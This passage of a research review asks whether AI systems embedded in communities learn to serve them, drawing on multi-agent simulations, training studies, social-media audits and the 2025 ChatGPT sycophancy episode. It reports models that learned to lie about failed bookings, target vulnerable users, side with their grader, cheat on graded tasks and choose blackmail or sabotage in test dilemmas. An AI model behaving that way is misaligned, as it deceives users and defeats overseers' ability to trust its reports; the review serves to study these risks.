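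When a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before, the average trip took 64 minutes. The researchers then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see the message and switch to that road, and the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents stayed on the crowded road, apparently because each expected the others to leave it. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, an agent on the crowded road could have cut its trip from 95 minutes to 26 if it had been the only one to switch.

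The agents' own travel times showed every day that their choice was slow, but the pattern still lasted for 100 rounds. This is a problem for the feedback claim, because accurate and immediate feedback did not correct the behaviour. The behaviour changed when the researchers replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times. Nearly everyone crowded onto the other road on the first day, but the average trip later fell to between 67 and 74 minutes, from 92 before the change. Giving the warning to only 5 of 20 agents, while the rest saw travel times, produced an average of 65 minutes, better than warning all of them or none.

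The warning's effect varied between models, adding only about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 70 to 75 minutes under the warning. But the newer GPT-6 Luna agents, at their default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning, so more reasoning doesn't reliably solve the problem.

Correct information can cause crowding too. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave agents jobs to run on two servers. In the main test, nine jobs remained and there was time for one more attempt. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two. The official status report still listed A as out of service, but every agent saw a record showing that A had just completed a job.

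With four of the five models tested, nearly every agent chose A, so the groups completed about six jobs and left B idle. If each agent had chosen A independently with a probability of 74%, the groups would have averaged 7.4. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent too many jobs to the smaller server and completed only 4.9. The record did help GPT-6.1 Sol, which completed 2.1 jobs without it and 6 with it. That was still well short of the available eight, because the agents could not use evidence that A was working to divide themselves between A and B.

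Giving each agent a different random number, without instructions for using it, raised Sol's average from 6 to 7.25 and Gemini's from 5.0 to 7.25. When everyone in a group got the same number, Sol's average fell to 5.1, so the numbers helped by making the agents differ. Claude Haiku 5.5 kept choosing A regardless of its number. Crowding did no damage when A had room for all the remaining jobs or there was time for a second attempt.

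If a hundred farm agents built on the same model read that the east canal has reopened, they may all request water from it that morning. Having them take turns or start at different times would address this more directly than telling each of them more about the canal.

### From simulated groups to real communities

GPT-4o attacked far less often after one added sentence, and a different added sentence lengthened the simulated commute by half an hour. The exact rates therefore depend on the model and wording. The capacity result generalizes better, because nine jobs can't fit on a server with room for six, whichever model sends them.

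The 100 rounds of the farming game don't correspond to any number of years, because Chassang set high rates of replacement and mutation to make the simulations cheaper. The game also leaves out anything people might do in response, such as restoring a lost principle or cutting off a farm that stopped sharing.

Agents that cooperate in a simulation may also lack the social norm their behaviour suggests. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a social norm rests on what members expect of one another, and that behaviour alone can't show whether agents have those expectations. Stewards that share water out of habit and stewards that share because they expect others to object if they don't could behave identically until a drought gave them a reason to stop.

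Most of the experiments also replace people with software. Language models played the voters in Ye and Steinhardt's marketing simulation, and the sepsis patients were records in a data set. The road study by Ezaki and colleagues is an exception, with 12 groups of 20 people. Trips averaged about 62 minutes whether the groups saw travel times or the tip with the warning. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept traffic balanced between the roads.

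The researchers then put people and GPT agents on the same roads and gave them all the tip and the warning. With 15 agents and 5 people, the average trip took 71 minutes, compared with about 96 in all-agent groups. People learned to use the road that the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes, while the agents' averaged 80. If those agents had been travelling for clients, the clients would have had the slower trips, and the improved group average would have hidden this. With 5 agents and 15 people, both people and agents averaged about 61 minutes.

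## Training experiments: what models learn from the people who rate them

The agents in those groups followed written instructions and were no longer being trained. An embedded steward would keep learning from the people around it, so its later behaviour would depend on what their ratings had taught it. In theory, a system trained on approval can get higher ratings by influencing the people who rate it. Researchers have trained language models on ratings to test whether the models learn to do this.

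### Users who were easy to influence

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already been through safety training. It held short conversations with users simulated by other language models, who gave it a thumbs up or a thumbs down. The researchers trained it to produce more of what got a thumbs up and less of what got a thumbs down, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model.

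In one setting, users wanted to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to discourage them from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, the model acted as a therapist to users who wanted encouragement for things like drug use or violence, and it learned to encourage them.

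At first, all the users rewarded this behaviour. Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did, while the rest preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognise the 2% from background details about each user. It encouraged them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. These details first suggested that the 2% were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result held without such hints.

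This kind of harm is hard to find by sampling. If it affected ten of a valley's 500 farmers (2%), an inspector who interviewed 20 at random would miss all ten about two-thirds of the time. Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language also did not detect the problem, because the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as it had before training.

The researchers mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of it, harmful behaviour fell only a little, although the benchmark scores improved. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect. A water office that filtered out false reports of delivered water might end up with a steward that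 persuades farmers they don't need water.

These conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so a short planning horizon did not keep the model honest. In theory, longer horizons should make manipulation worse. The researchers tried up to ten exchanges and saw no significant increase in harm, but training was so unstable that this result is only weak evidence against the theory.

Williams and colleagues think paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual rater who will score it. A local steward would know its raters well. The experiment used simulated users whose weaknesses the researchers designed, so it can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. But Google's larger Gemma 2 models learned similar habits, and OpenAI had to withdraw a flattering ChatGPT update the following year.

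### Siding with the grader

Lying about a booking is a trick for one situation, but a more capable model could learn the general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever scores the model's outputs, often an automated program. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this strategy reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the behaviour the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that does what they intend.

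The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether a model sides with its grader or its users by changing what it believed each wanted. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader wanted single quotation marks in computer code while users wanted double ones, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described only what each preferred, never how an AI system responded. If both copies tend to use the quotation marks they were taught the grader prefers, the model is siding with the grader.

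The researchers have to change both preferences together. When they changed only one party's preference in early trials, models sometimes inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. A model might then write single quotation marks to please its users, because it assumed they agreed with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that taught capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three points of coding style and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, invented European laws. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. When the conflict didn't involve the grader, as between users and OpenAI's leadership, the preference changed comparatively little. Training seems to have raised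 the grader's influence in particular, not just the model's responsiveness to the documents.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then faced a task it could complete only with that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
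| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Højmark and colleagues use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, for coding style because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move. The last column uses the same scale for honesty. The late checkpoint's 87% is close to its rate before it read any of the documents. The checkpoint kept its promises mainly when it thought the grader was checking for honesty.

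The evidence comes from one training run of one model, and the increase was weaker on some kinds of task. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). Training can therefore produce reward-seeking but does not always do so, and the type of training matters. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained in a way that taught it to cheat on coding tests. Its average shift towards the grader on one point of style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

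In these experiments, the users and the grader are different parties. But if the water office rewards its steward according to farmers' ratings, the farmers are both users and grader, and a reward-seeking steward will try to please them. The steward would seem successfully embedded until it caused damage that the farmers couldn't see or didn't suffer.

A model may also misbehave only when it thinks it is being graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable environments they could find. It cheated on graded tasks, but otherwise it behaved no worse than ordinary Claude, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible. A steward that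 farmers rate after every decision would always be in a graded setting. Nobody has tested whether a farmer's rating would affect such a model the same way an automated grader does.

The newest models cheat less often. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports on a test by the security start-up Gray Swan in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time across 25 scenarios. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 cheated 4.1% of the time, and models from several other developers cheated more than 10% of the time. The test measured cheating on assigned tasks, so a model could score well and still flatter the people who rate it.

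### Why variety may favour reward-seeking

Softmax and others hope that agents will learn to care for one another by living in rich, open-ended social worlds. Variety should stop an agent from relying on a trick that works in only one situation. But seeking reward works in many situations, so variety may not prevent it.

Teun van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to find out what makes misaligned traits spread, so that developers can deal with the cause.

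A related study, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows an equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the Price equation gives the change in a trait's average level as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄,

where z is the trait, w is how much each variant gets copied, and the bars denote averages. Suppose 20 of a steward's 100 reports flatter the farmers. Farmers approve 80% of the flattering reports and 60% of the others, and training copies reports in proportion to approval. The covariance is 0.032 and the average approval is 0.64, so flattery rises by 0.05, from 20% of reports to 25%.

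Even if the farmers don't like flattery, it spreads along with clarity when the clearest reports also happen to be the flattering ones. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* demonstrated this in a small artificial system, where a trait that was not part of the reward became more common because it was correlated with something that was. The equation closely matched the increase.

The framework by van der Weij and co-authors predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing will favour strategies that work across environments. Suppose developers run 10,000 training episodes, divided evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in at most 1,000 episodes if there are ten environments, and in at most ten episodes if there are 1,000 environments. A strategy that works everywhere can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes in either case,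 so greater variety increases its advantage.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier blog post, reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the environments are varied enough. The boundary between cases where it dominates and cases where it doesn't is roughly a straight line when starting probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting probability can be offset by multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

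Caring about people also works in many environments, so training in varied environments doesn't by itself favor care or reward-seeking. Suppose people's ratings match their interests in 95 of 100 social environments. A caring agent and a reward-seeking one both score well in those 95, but only the reward-seeking agent scores well in the other five. It keeps that advantage if designers add more environments with the same proportion of inaccurate ratings. Designers would have to make the ratings more accurate, or start with a model in which care is already much more common than reward-seeking.

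Inaccurate ratings have this effect in practice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained language models on four kinds of game with loopholes, including one where a model could tamper with its reward and another where it evaluated its own work. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

### Alignment training that carried over

Starting with a better model is more promising. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it took the unethical option in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Sizes are in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads.

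| Extra training | Size | Unethical choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI declining the unethical option in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked with a small fraction of the text, even though it was quite different from the test, in which the AI had to act in a dilemma itself rather than discuss one that a person faced. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to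 19%.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI characters who behave well. Few of the stories resembled the test, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded harmlessness.

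When Kutasov and colleagues varied simple training conversations by adding more complicated instructions and descriptions of tools that the model didn't need, its behaviour on the dilemmas improved faster than with the simple conversations alone. This is compatible with the prediction about reward-seeking, because these environments rewarded harmless conduct and the dilemmas tested for it. We can't tell from the improvement whether the model had learned to avoid harm or to recognise what its graders wanted. The researchers don't believe that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in environments that encourage cheating. A steward would be in such an environment if it was rewarded for farmers' approval and could deceive them.

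OpenAI obtained a similar transfer through reinforcement learning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models*, OpenAI added to the training a small share of realistic conversations that tested traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. The model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks. Training on health conversations alone also made it less deceptive in other subjects. Later attempts to train in harmful behaviour affected it less than they affected an ordinary model, but it still responded to helpful instructions. That persistence would be valuable in an embedded steward, because some of the feedback it receives over the years will be bad.

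A third method shows that ratings alone may determine little of what a model learns. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes work by Chloe Li and colleagues in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They first trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences to pro-American values, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to affordability. They then trained both copies on identical statements of those preferences. The first copy went on to favour pro-American positions on policy, while the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion.

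Two stewards could therefore learn different lessons from identical ratings by the same farmers. If the farmers approve whenever water goes to the oldest farms, one steward might conclude that seniority matters and the other that those farms have the driest soil. Having the farmers explain their ratings, or telling the stewards the valley's rules before they start, might prevent this. Li and colleagues used the same method to teach models why they should behave safely. In scenarios where an agent learns it faces shutdown, harmful choices fell from 54% to 7% in one model and from 68% to 5% in another, but the team didn't test whether the effect persists through reinforcement learning.

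In all of this work, developers chose the values or traits and prepared the training material. The results are good evidence that alignment can carry over to new situations, but they give little support to the membership claim, because none of the models acquired its values by depending on a community.

### The comparison that is missing

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) comes closest to testing that claim. In its mathematical model, many copies of an agent each choose between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation, the environment rewards one choice and eliminates every copy that made the other. If it rewards the task 80% of the time, the population grows fastest in the long run when 80% of copies choose the task and 20% follow the rule. As in Lo and Zhao's insurance model, the mixture keeps the population from dying out all at once.

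An agent doesn't know these frequencies in advance, but it can learn them by keeping a tally. Brennan and colleagues call this socialisation when people supply the rewards. They compare it with giving the task and the rule fixed weights, which lets a valuable enough task outweigh the rule even where people never reward breaking it. An agent that keeps a tally learns to respect such a rule.

They also ask what happens when a socialised agent moves to an environment that rewards only task completion. Leaving aside its initial assumptions, suppose a steward has seen people reward conduct 90 times and the task 10 times, and follows the rule in that proportion. After 20 task-only rewards, violations rise from 10% to 25%, and after 80 they reach 50%. With twice as much earlier experience in the same proportions, reaching 50% would take 160 task-only rewards. But if the steward remembers only its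 latest 100 experiences, violations reach 50% after about 45 task-only rewards and 100% after 100.

This supports keeping a steward in contact with people throughout its working life and retraining it with care. But the tally records whatever people reward. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulated environment can socialise an agent into bad behaviour as effectively as a good environment can improve its behaviour. If a steward has already persuaded farmers to reward the wrong things, more experience with those farmers will entrench the error.

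Their experiments use only small neural networks, and they propose testing language models in future work. No published experiment appears to have trained matched language models with and without responsive social partners and then compared their behavior. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether living with others teaches a model to care about them.

The experiment could let a model work for months with people who remember its conduct, object to it and can stop cooperating. A second copy would train on recordings of those interactions, so it would see similar conversations and ratings but couldn't influence anyone. Researchers would then give both copies power over strangers who couldn't rate or punish them. If the copy with live partners treated the strangers better, that would support the membership claim. If it only won higher ratings from its own partners, it might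 just have learned how to please them.

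## Observations of AI systems in use

Recommender systems and chatbots already learn from the reactions of hundreds of millions of people. None of them is a local steward of the kind Tang and Green propose, because a company controls each one and can change it without asking its users. But their feedback comes from real people, whereas a language model that learned to lie about bookings was trained on feedback from simulated users.

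### Whether feeds change people or serve them

A feed ranked by engagement starts with the items a user is most likely to click, like or answer. Trivedi and colleagues write that polarisation is a by-product of this kind of ranking's success. The results of field studies are more mixed.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, audited Twitter's feed. They asked users about the posts the algorithm had picked for them and the posts they would have seen in date order. The algorithm's picks were angrier and more hostile to the other political side, and they made users feel worse about that side. Users didn't prefer the political posts it picked, so the ranking didn't just reflect their stated preferences. Ranking by those preferences would have reduced the hostility, but it might also have shown people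 more of what they already agreed with. The audit measured reactions to single posts, so it doesn't show whether the feed had a lasting effect on anyone's views.

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues looked for lasting change by moving consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a date-ordered feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw different material, including more posts from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

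An experiment on X suggests one reason for that null result. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to an algorithmic or a date-ordered feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on moved people towards conservative positions on some issues, but switching it off had no comparable effect. People had started following conservative activists while the algorithm was on, and they kept following them after it was switched off. A study that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss changes the algorithm has already made. If the council suspended its steward for a month and found the farmers' opinions unchanged, that would not show that the steward had never influenced them.

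The X experiment is good evidence that a recommender can change its users' opinions, although the algorithm didn't significantly change how people felt about the opposing party. The experiment doesn't show that the system learned to change opinions because doing so raised its reward, as the theory of user tampering describes. The algorithm could have shifted opinions merely by promoting posts that drew replies.

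Researchers can reorder a social media feed without the platform's cooperation, and doing so can slightly change how users feel about the opposing political party. In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) gave 1,256 X users a browser extension that showed them more or fewer posts hostile to the other party. After ten days, the users' feelings about that party had moved by about two points on a 100-point scale.

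### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI explains in a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that it trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

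A small change in the weight given to users' ratings can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal gives a plain answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings have weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the plain answer scores 0.8 − 0.3w and the flattering one scores 0.6 + 0.3w. Training switches from favouring the plain answer to favouring the flattering one when w rises above one-third.

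Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the standard tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released it based on the users' response. The company monitored early use over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The correction started within four days of the first release.

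The model's flattery looks like feedback capture, because it pleased the people rating the model while serving them worse. But OpenAI calls its diagnosis an early assessment and doesn't report retraining the model without the ratings to see whether the flattery went away, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

The episode also gives the feedback claim some support, since real use exposed within days a fault that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI watched user feedback among other signals that weekend, but it doesn't say how much of the warning came from users and how much from its own monitoring. The fault was easy to correct in some respects, because the flattery was conspicuous and OpenAI still had the old model. Users could complain, but only OpenAI could restore that model, which it could do for everyone. If the update had misled only a few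 susceptible people, as the model that Williams and colleagues trained did, it might have lasted much longer.

As a remedy, OpenAI said it would let behavioural problems block a release even when users reacted well in trials, and would give more weight to hands-on testers. This reduces its reliance on users' immediate approval, which fits poorly with the idea that a system should learn mainly from its community.

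### What Claude's users approved of

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined a less obvious form of the same problem. The researchers used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four worked at Anthropic.

One study looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. A person's values rarely show in a transcript, so the study mostly measured the potential for such distortion. It counted distortion as actual only if the conversation contained some sign of it, such as a user regretting a message Claude had written.

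| What may be distorted | Example | Severe potential | Signs that it happened | Users' ratings where it happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beliefs | Claude confirms that a user is the target of a conspiracy | 0.076% | 0.048% | Above average |
| Value judgements | Claude rules that a user's partner is toxic and should be left | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found | Below average |
| Actions | Claude scripts messages to a partner, and the user sends them unchanged | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% | Below average |

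The first rate is about one conversation in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The risk also depended heavily on the subject. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software, which made up roughly 40% of use.

These rates are approximate. The classifier's severity rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that a human rated "moderate" and the classifier rated "severe" would count as agreement. The rates also exclude users who later regretted Claude's advice but never told Claude.

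The ratings come from a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or down over about a year. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more approval than average. Approval was well below average when people had acted on Claude's advice and shown regret, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

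People who rate an AI system can therefore report harm that they notice and still reward harm that they don't. A farmer will complain if they plant early on the steward's advice and lose the crop, but may thank the steward for convincing them that the aquifer is full when it isn't.

It is less clear how much Claude changed users' beliefs. It seldom made things up. More often, users asked Claude to confirm a suspicion they already had, it did so emphatically, and they built on the answer. In most groups of such conversations, the distortion grew as the exchange went on. But Sharma and colleagues had no comparison group of similar people who talked to a friend, searched the web or kept their suspicions to themselves, so some users might have reached the same beliefs without Claude.

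Developers don't have to train on raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts written to get an assistant to take over a user's judgement. They generated up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one the preference model scored highest. This selection didn't make disempowering answers much more or less common. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to value helpful, honest and harmless answers, was more neutral than users' ratings but didn't correct the problem.

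Among conversations that users rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose over the year, most sharply from about June 2025. The release of new Claude models shortly before may have contributed, but users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The data can't separate these explanations. These findings concern individuals in single conversations, which is a much narrower subject than the gradual disempowerment of whole societies.

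### Overseers who stop checking

An AI agent that carries out long tasks may ask its user for permission dozens of times a day. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that these requests wear down the attention and skill that oversight needs. People grow tired and approve them without reading closely. If developers then count approvals as successes and train on them, the system may learn to write confident, easily skimmed plans that get even less scrutiny.

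Suppose the steward submits 100 gate plans a week to a council engineer, and five of them are bad. An alert engineer rejects four of the five, so the approval rate is 96%. A tired engineer rejects only one, so the rate rises to 99% even though the plans are no better. Training on the approvals then reinforces four bad plans instead of one.

Mitchell and colleagues present this loop, from tired overseers through retraining to plans that are harder to check, as a possibility. The studies they cite support parts of it. In one, experienced programmers assumed that an agent's plan accurately described what it would do and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues don't cite a deployed system in which anyone has followed the whole loop.

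Medicine offers some direct evidence of the loss of skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. It also measured unaided skill rather than oversight of the AI, but a doctor who finds fewer growths alone is less likely to notice one the AI has missed.

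One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and requires the user to authorise each step during the task. This distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

Some of their remedies would also measure the problem. The council could put ten deliberately bad gate plans in the engineer's queue each month and block them from reaching the canal. If the engineer caught eight in spring and three in autumn, the council would know that oversight had weakened, even if complaints hadn't risen. It could also have staff run the gates without the steward for a few days each season, and have engineers write down their own settings before seeing the steward's. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace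 surveillance that managers could use for other purposes, and that users may dislike systems designed to keep them alert.

### Taiwan's assembly and the law on scam advertisements

Taiwan offers a more favourable case. In 2024, scammers filled its social media with advertisements in which AI-generated copies of well-known people recommended fake investments. Tang says that the government texted 200,000 randomly chosen people and that 447 of them met online in 44 groups, while AI transcribed and sorted their arguments. Tang also says that 85% endorsed the resulting package of measures, and that advertisements impersonating people fell by 94% within a year because "we gave people a voice".

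Official records contain figures close to both of these but describe the assembly differently. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, the meeting on 23 March 2024 was about how large platforms should use AI to deal with false information in general, and none of its four topics was scam advertising. The published results show the level of support for individual statements before and after the discussion, not for a package.

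| Statement | Support before | Support after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Platforms should bear the main responsibility for information integrity | 88.5% | 85.3% |
| The government should bear the main responsibility | 87.2% | 86.2% |
| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI damages information integrity | 89.9% | 85.5% |
| The government should suspend AI systems that violate the standards until their operators fix them | 90.4% | 83.5% |
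| Platforms should have to disclose their algorithms | 83.1% | 55.6% |

Most participants already favoured stronger rules before the assembly, and this majority shrank slightly during it. Discussion made people more cautious, most of all about algorithms, and they scored a little better on a knowledge quiz afterwards. The organisers matched participants to the population by sex, age and region. But only 1,760 people had given usable replies to the 200,000 texts, and about 88% of those who took part had a college degree or higher, so less educated people had little say.

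Taiwan had also begun moving toward the law before the assembly met. In 2023 it passed a law requiring platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products, according to a Reuters investigation of internal Meta documents published by Carrier Management (2025). When the ministry wrote up the assembly, the cabinet had recently proposed a broader anti-fraud act, and the ministry described the citizens' views as in line with it. The assembly may have made the act easier to pass, but these records don't show that it supplied the main provisions. Tang says the law came two months after the assembly. The act took effect on 31 July, about four months after the assembly, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows*.

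The Meta documents show how much the penalties mattered. After the 2023 law, Meta asked for more time and then failed to satisfy the regulators. In 2024 the regulators told platforms to verify all advertisers and threatened to fine Meta $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement. Meta's staff calculated that the fines could exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan and that leaving would cost less than disobeying. Meta then verified its advertisers ahead of the deadline. In another talk, Tang also credits the law, particularly a rule that makes a platform liable for victims' losses if it leaves up an advertisement flagged as a scam.

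The ministry told Reuters that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96% and impersonations by 94%, and it credited the stricter rules. Verification alone probably can't account for so large a drop. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately cut scam advertisements in Taiwan and Singapore by at most 29%. Fraud was also declining in channels that the advertising rules don't cover. Focus Taiwan's *Phone, text scam attempts fall 36.97% year-on-year in Taiwan* (2026) reports a drop of about 37% in scam calls and texts during 2025. If advertisements had fallen by 37% for the same wider reasons and verification had removed 29% of the rest, 45 out of every 100 would have remained, whereas a 94% drop leaves six. The measures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that fines, liability, faster removal and detection could have contributed much of the drop.

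AI helped detect scam advertisements. Taiwan's government built a system that scans advertisements on Meta's platforms and opened a portal where anyone can report an advertisement. The Ministry of Digital Affairs says in a September 2026 update that platforms turn the fraud patterns it reports to them into training data and detection rules. This is the kind of working feedback channel that advocates of embedding want. Meta removed 10.9 million scam advertisements in Taiwan between March 2024 and mid-July 2026, but that number could be high because detection was good or because there were many scams. Nobody has published an estimate of what AI added. In the assembly, AI's role was to help run the discussion, and no groups met without it for comparison.

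The case is therefore stronger evidence for sanctions than for deliberation or AI. DKI APCSS's *Competing in the Cognitive Domain* reports that losses from online scams fell by 50% in the first year of Taiwan's anti-fraud initiative, a large improvement but about half the size of the headline figure, the reported fall in advertisements.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

When Meta blocked unverified advertisers in Taiwan, some of the harm moved abroad. Many scammers advertise in several countries at once, and Meta's algorithms showed the blocked advertisements more often elsewhere. According to one internal document, the revenue had been rerouted to other countries, and this "would go for harm as well". In a test of Meta's system published in the Taipei Times (2025), a reporter could not place scam-like advertisements in Taiwan or Singapore but could select the United States, Britain,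 the EU, India and Brazil. A Meta tool then used AI to produce alternative versions that might be more enticing.

Measuring only local effects could make the local-scope claim look better supported than it is. Taiwan's rules protected people in Taiwan, but the system they governed was global and sold the space to someone else. Similarly, if a valley capped its steward's water withdrawals, the operator could make up the lost harvest by pumping more in the next valley.

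Meta responded differently in Japan, where regulators were considering similar rules. It had learned that the regulators judged its progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were searching for, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the scams that came up. Eventually they went four days without finding any. A senior legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rules that Meta had feared.

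Meta says this was not misleading, because it removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. It did remove them from both, but it concentrated on the advertisements that regulators were likely to find, so the search results improved more than the platforms did. This is feedback capture by a company, and no AI system had to plan it. The regulators could have made this kind of capture harder by checking a random sample of what Japanese users saw.

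### Canals and fisheries

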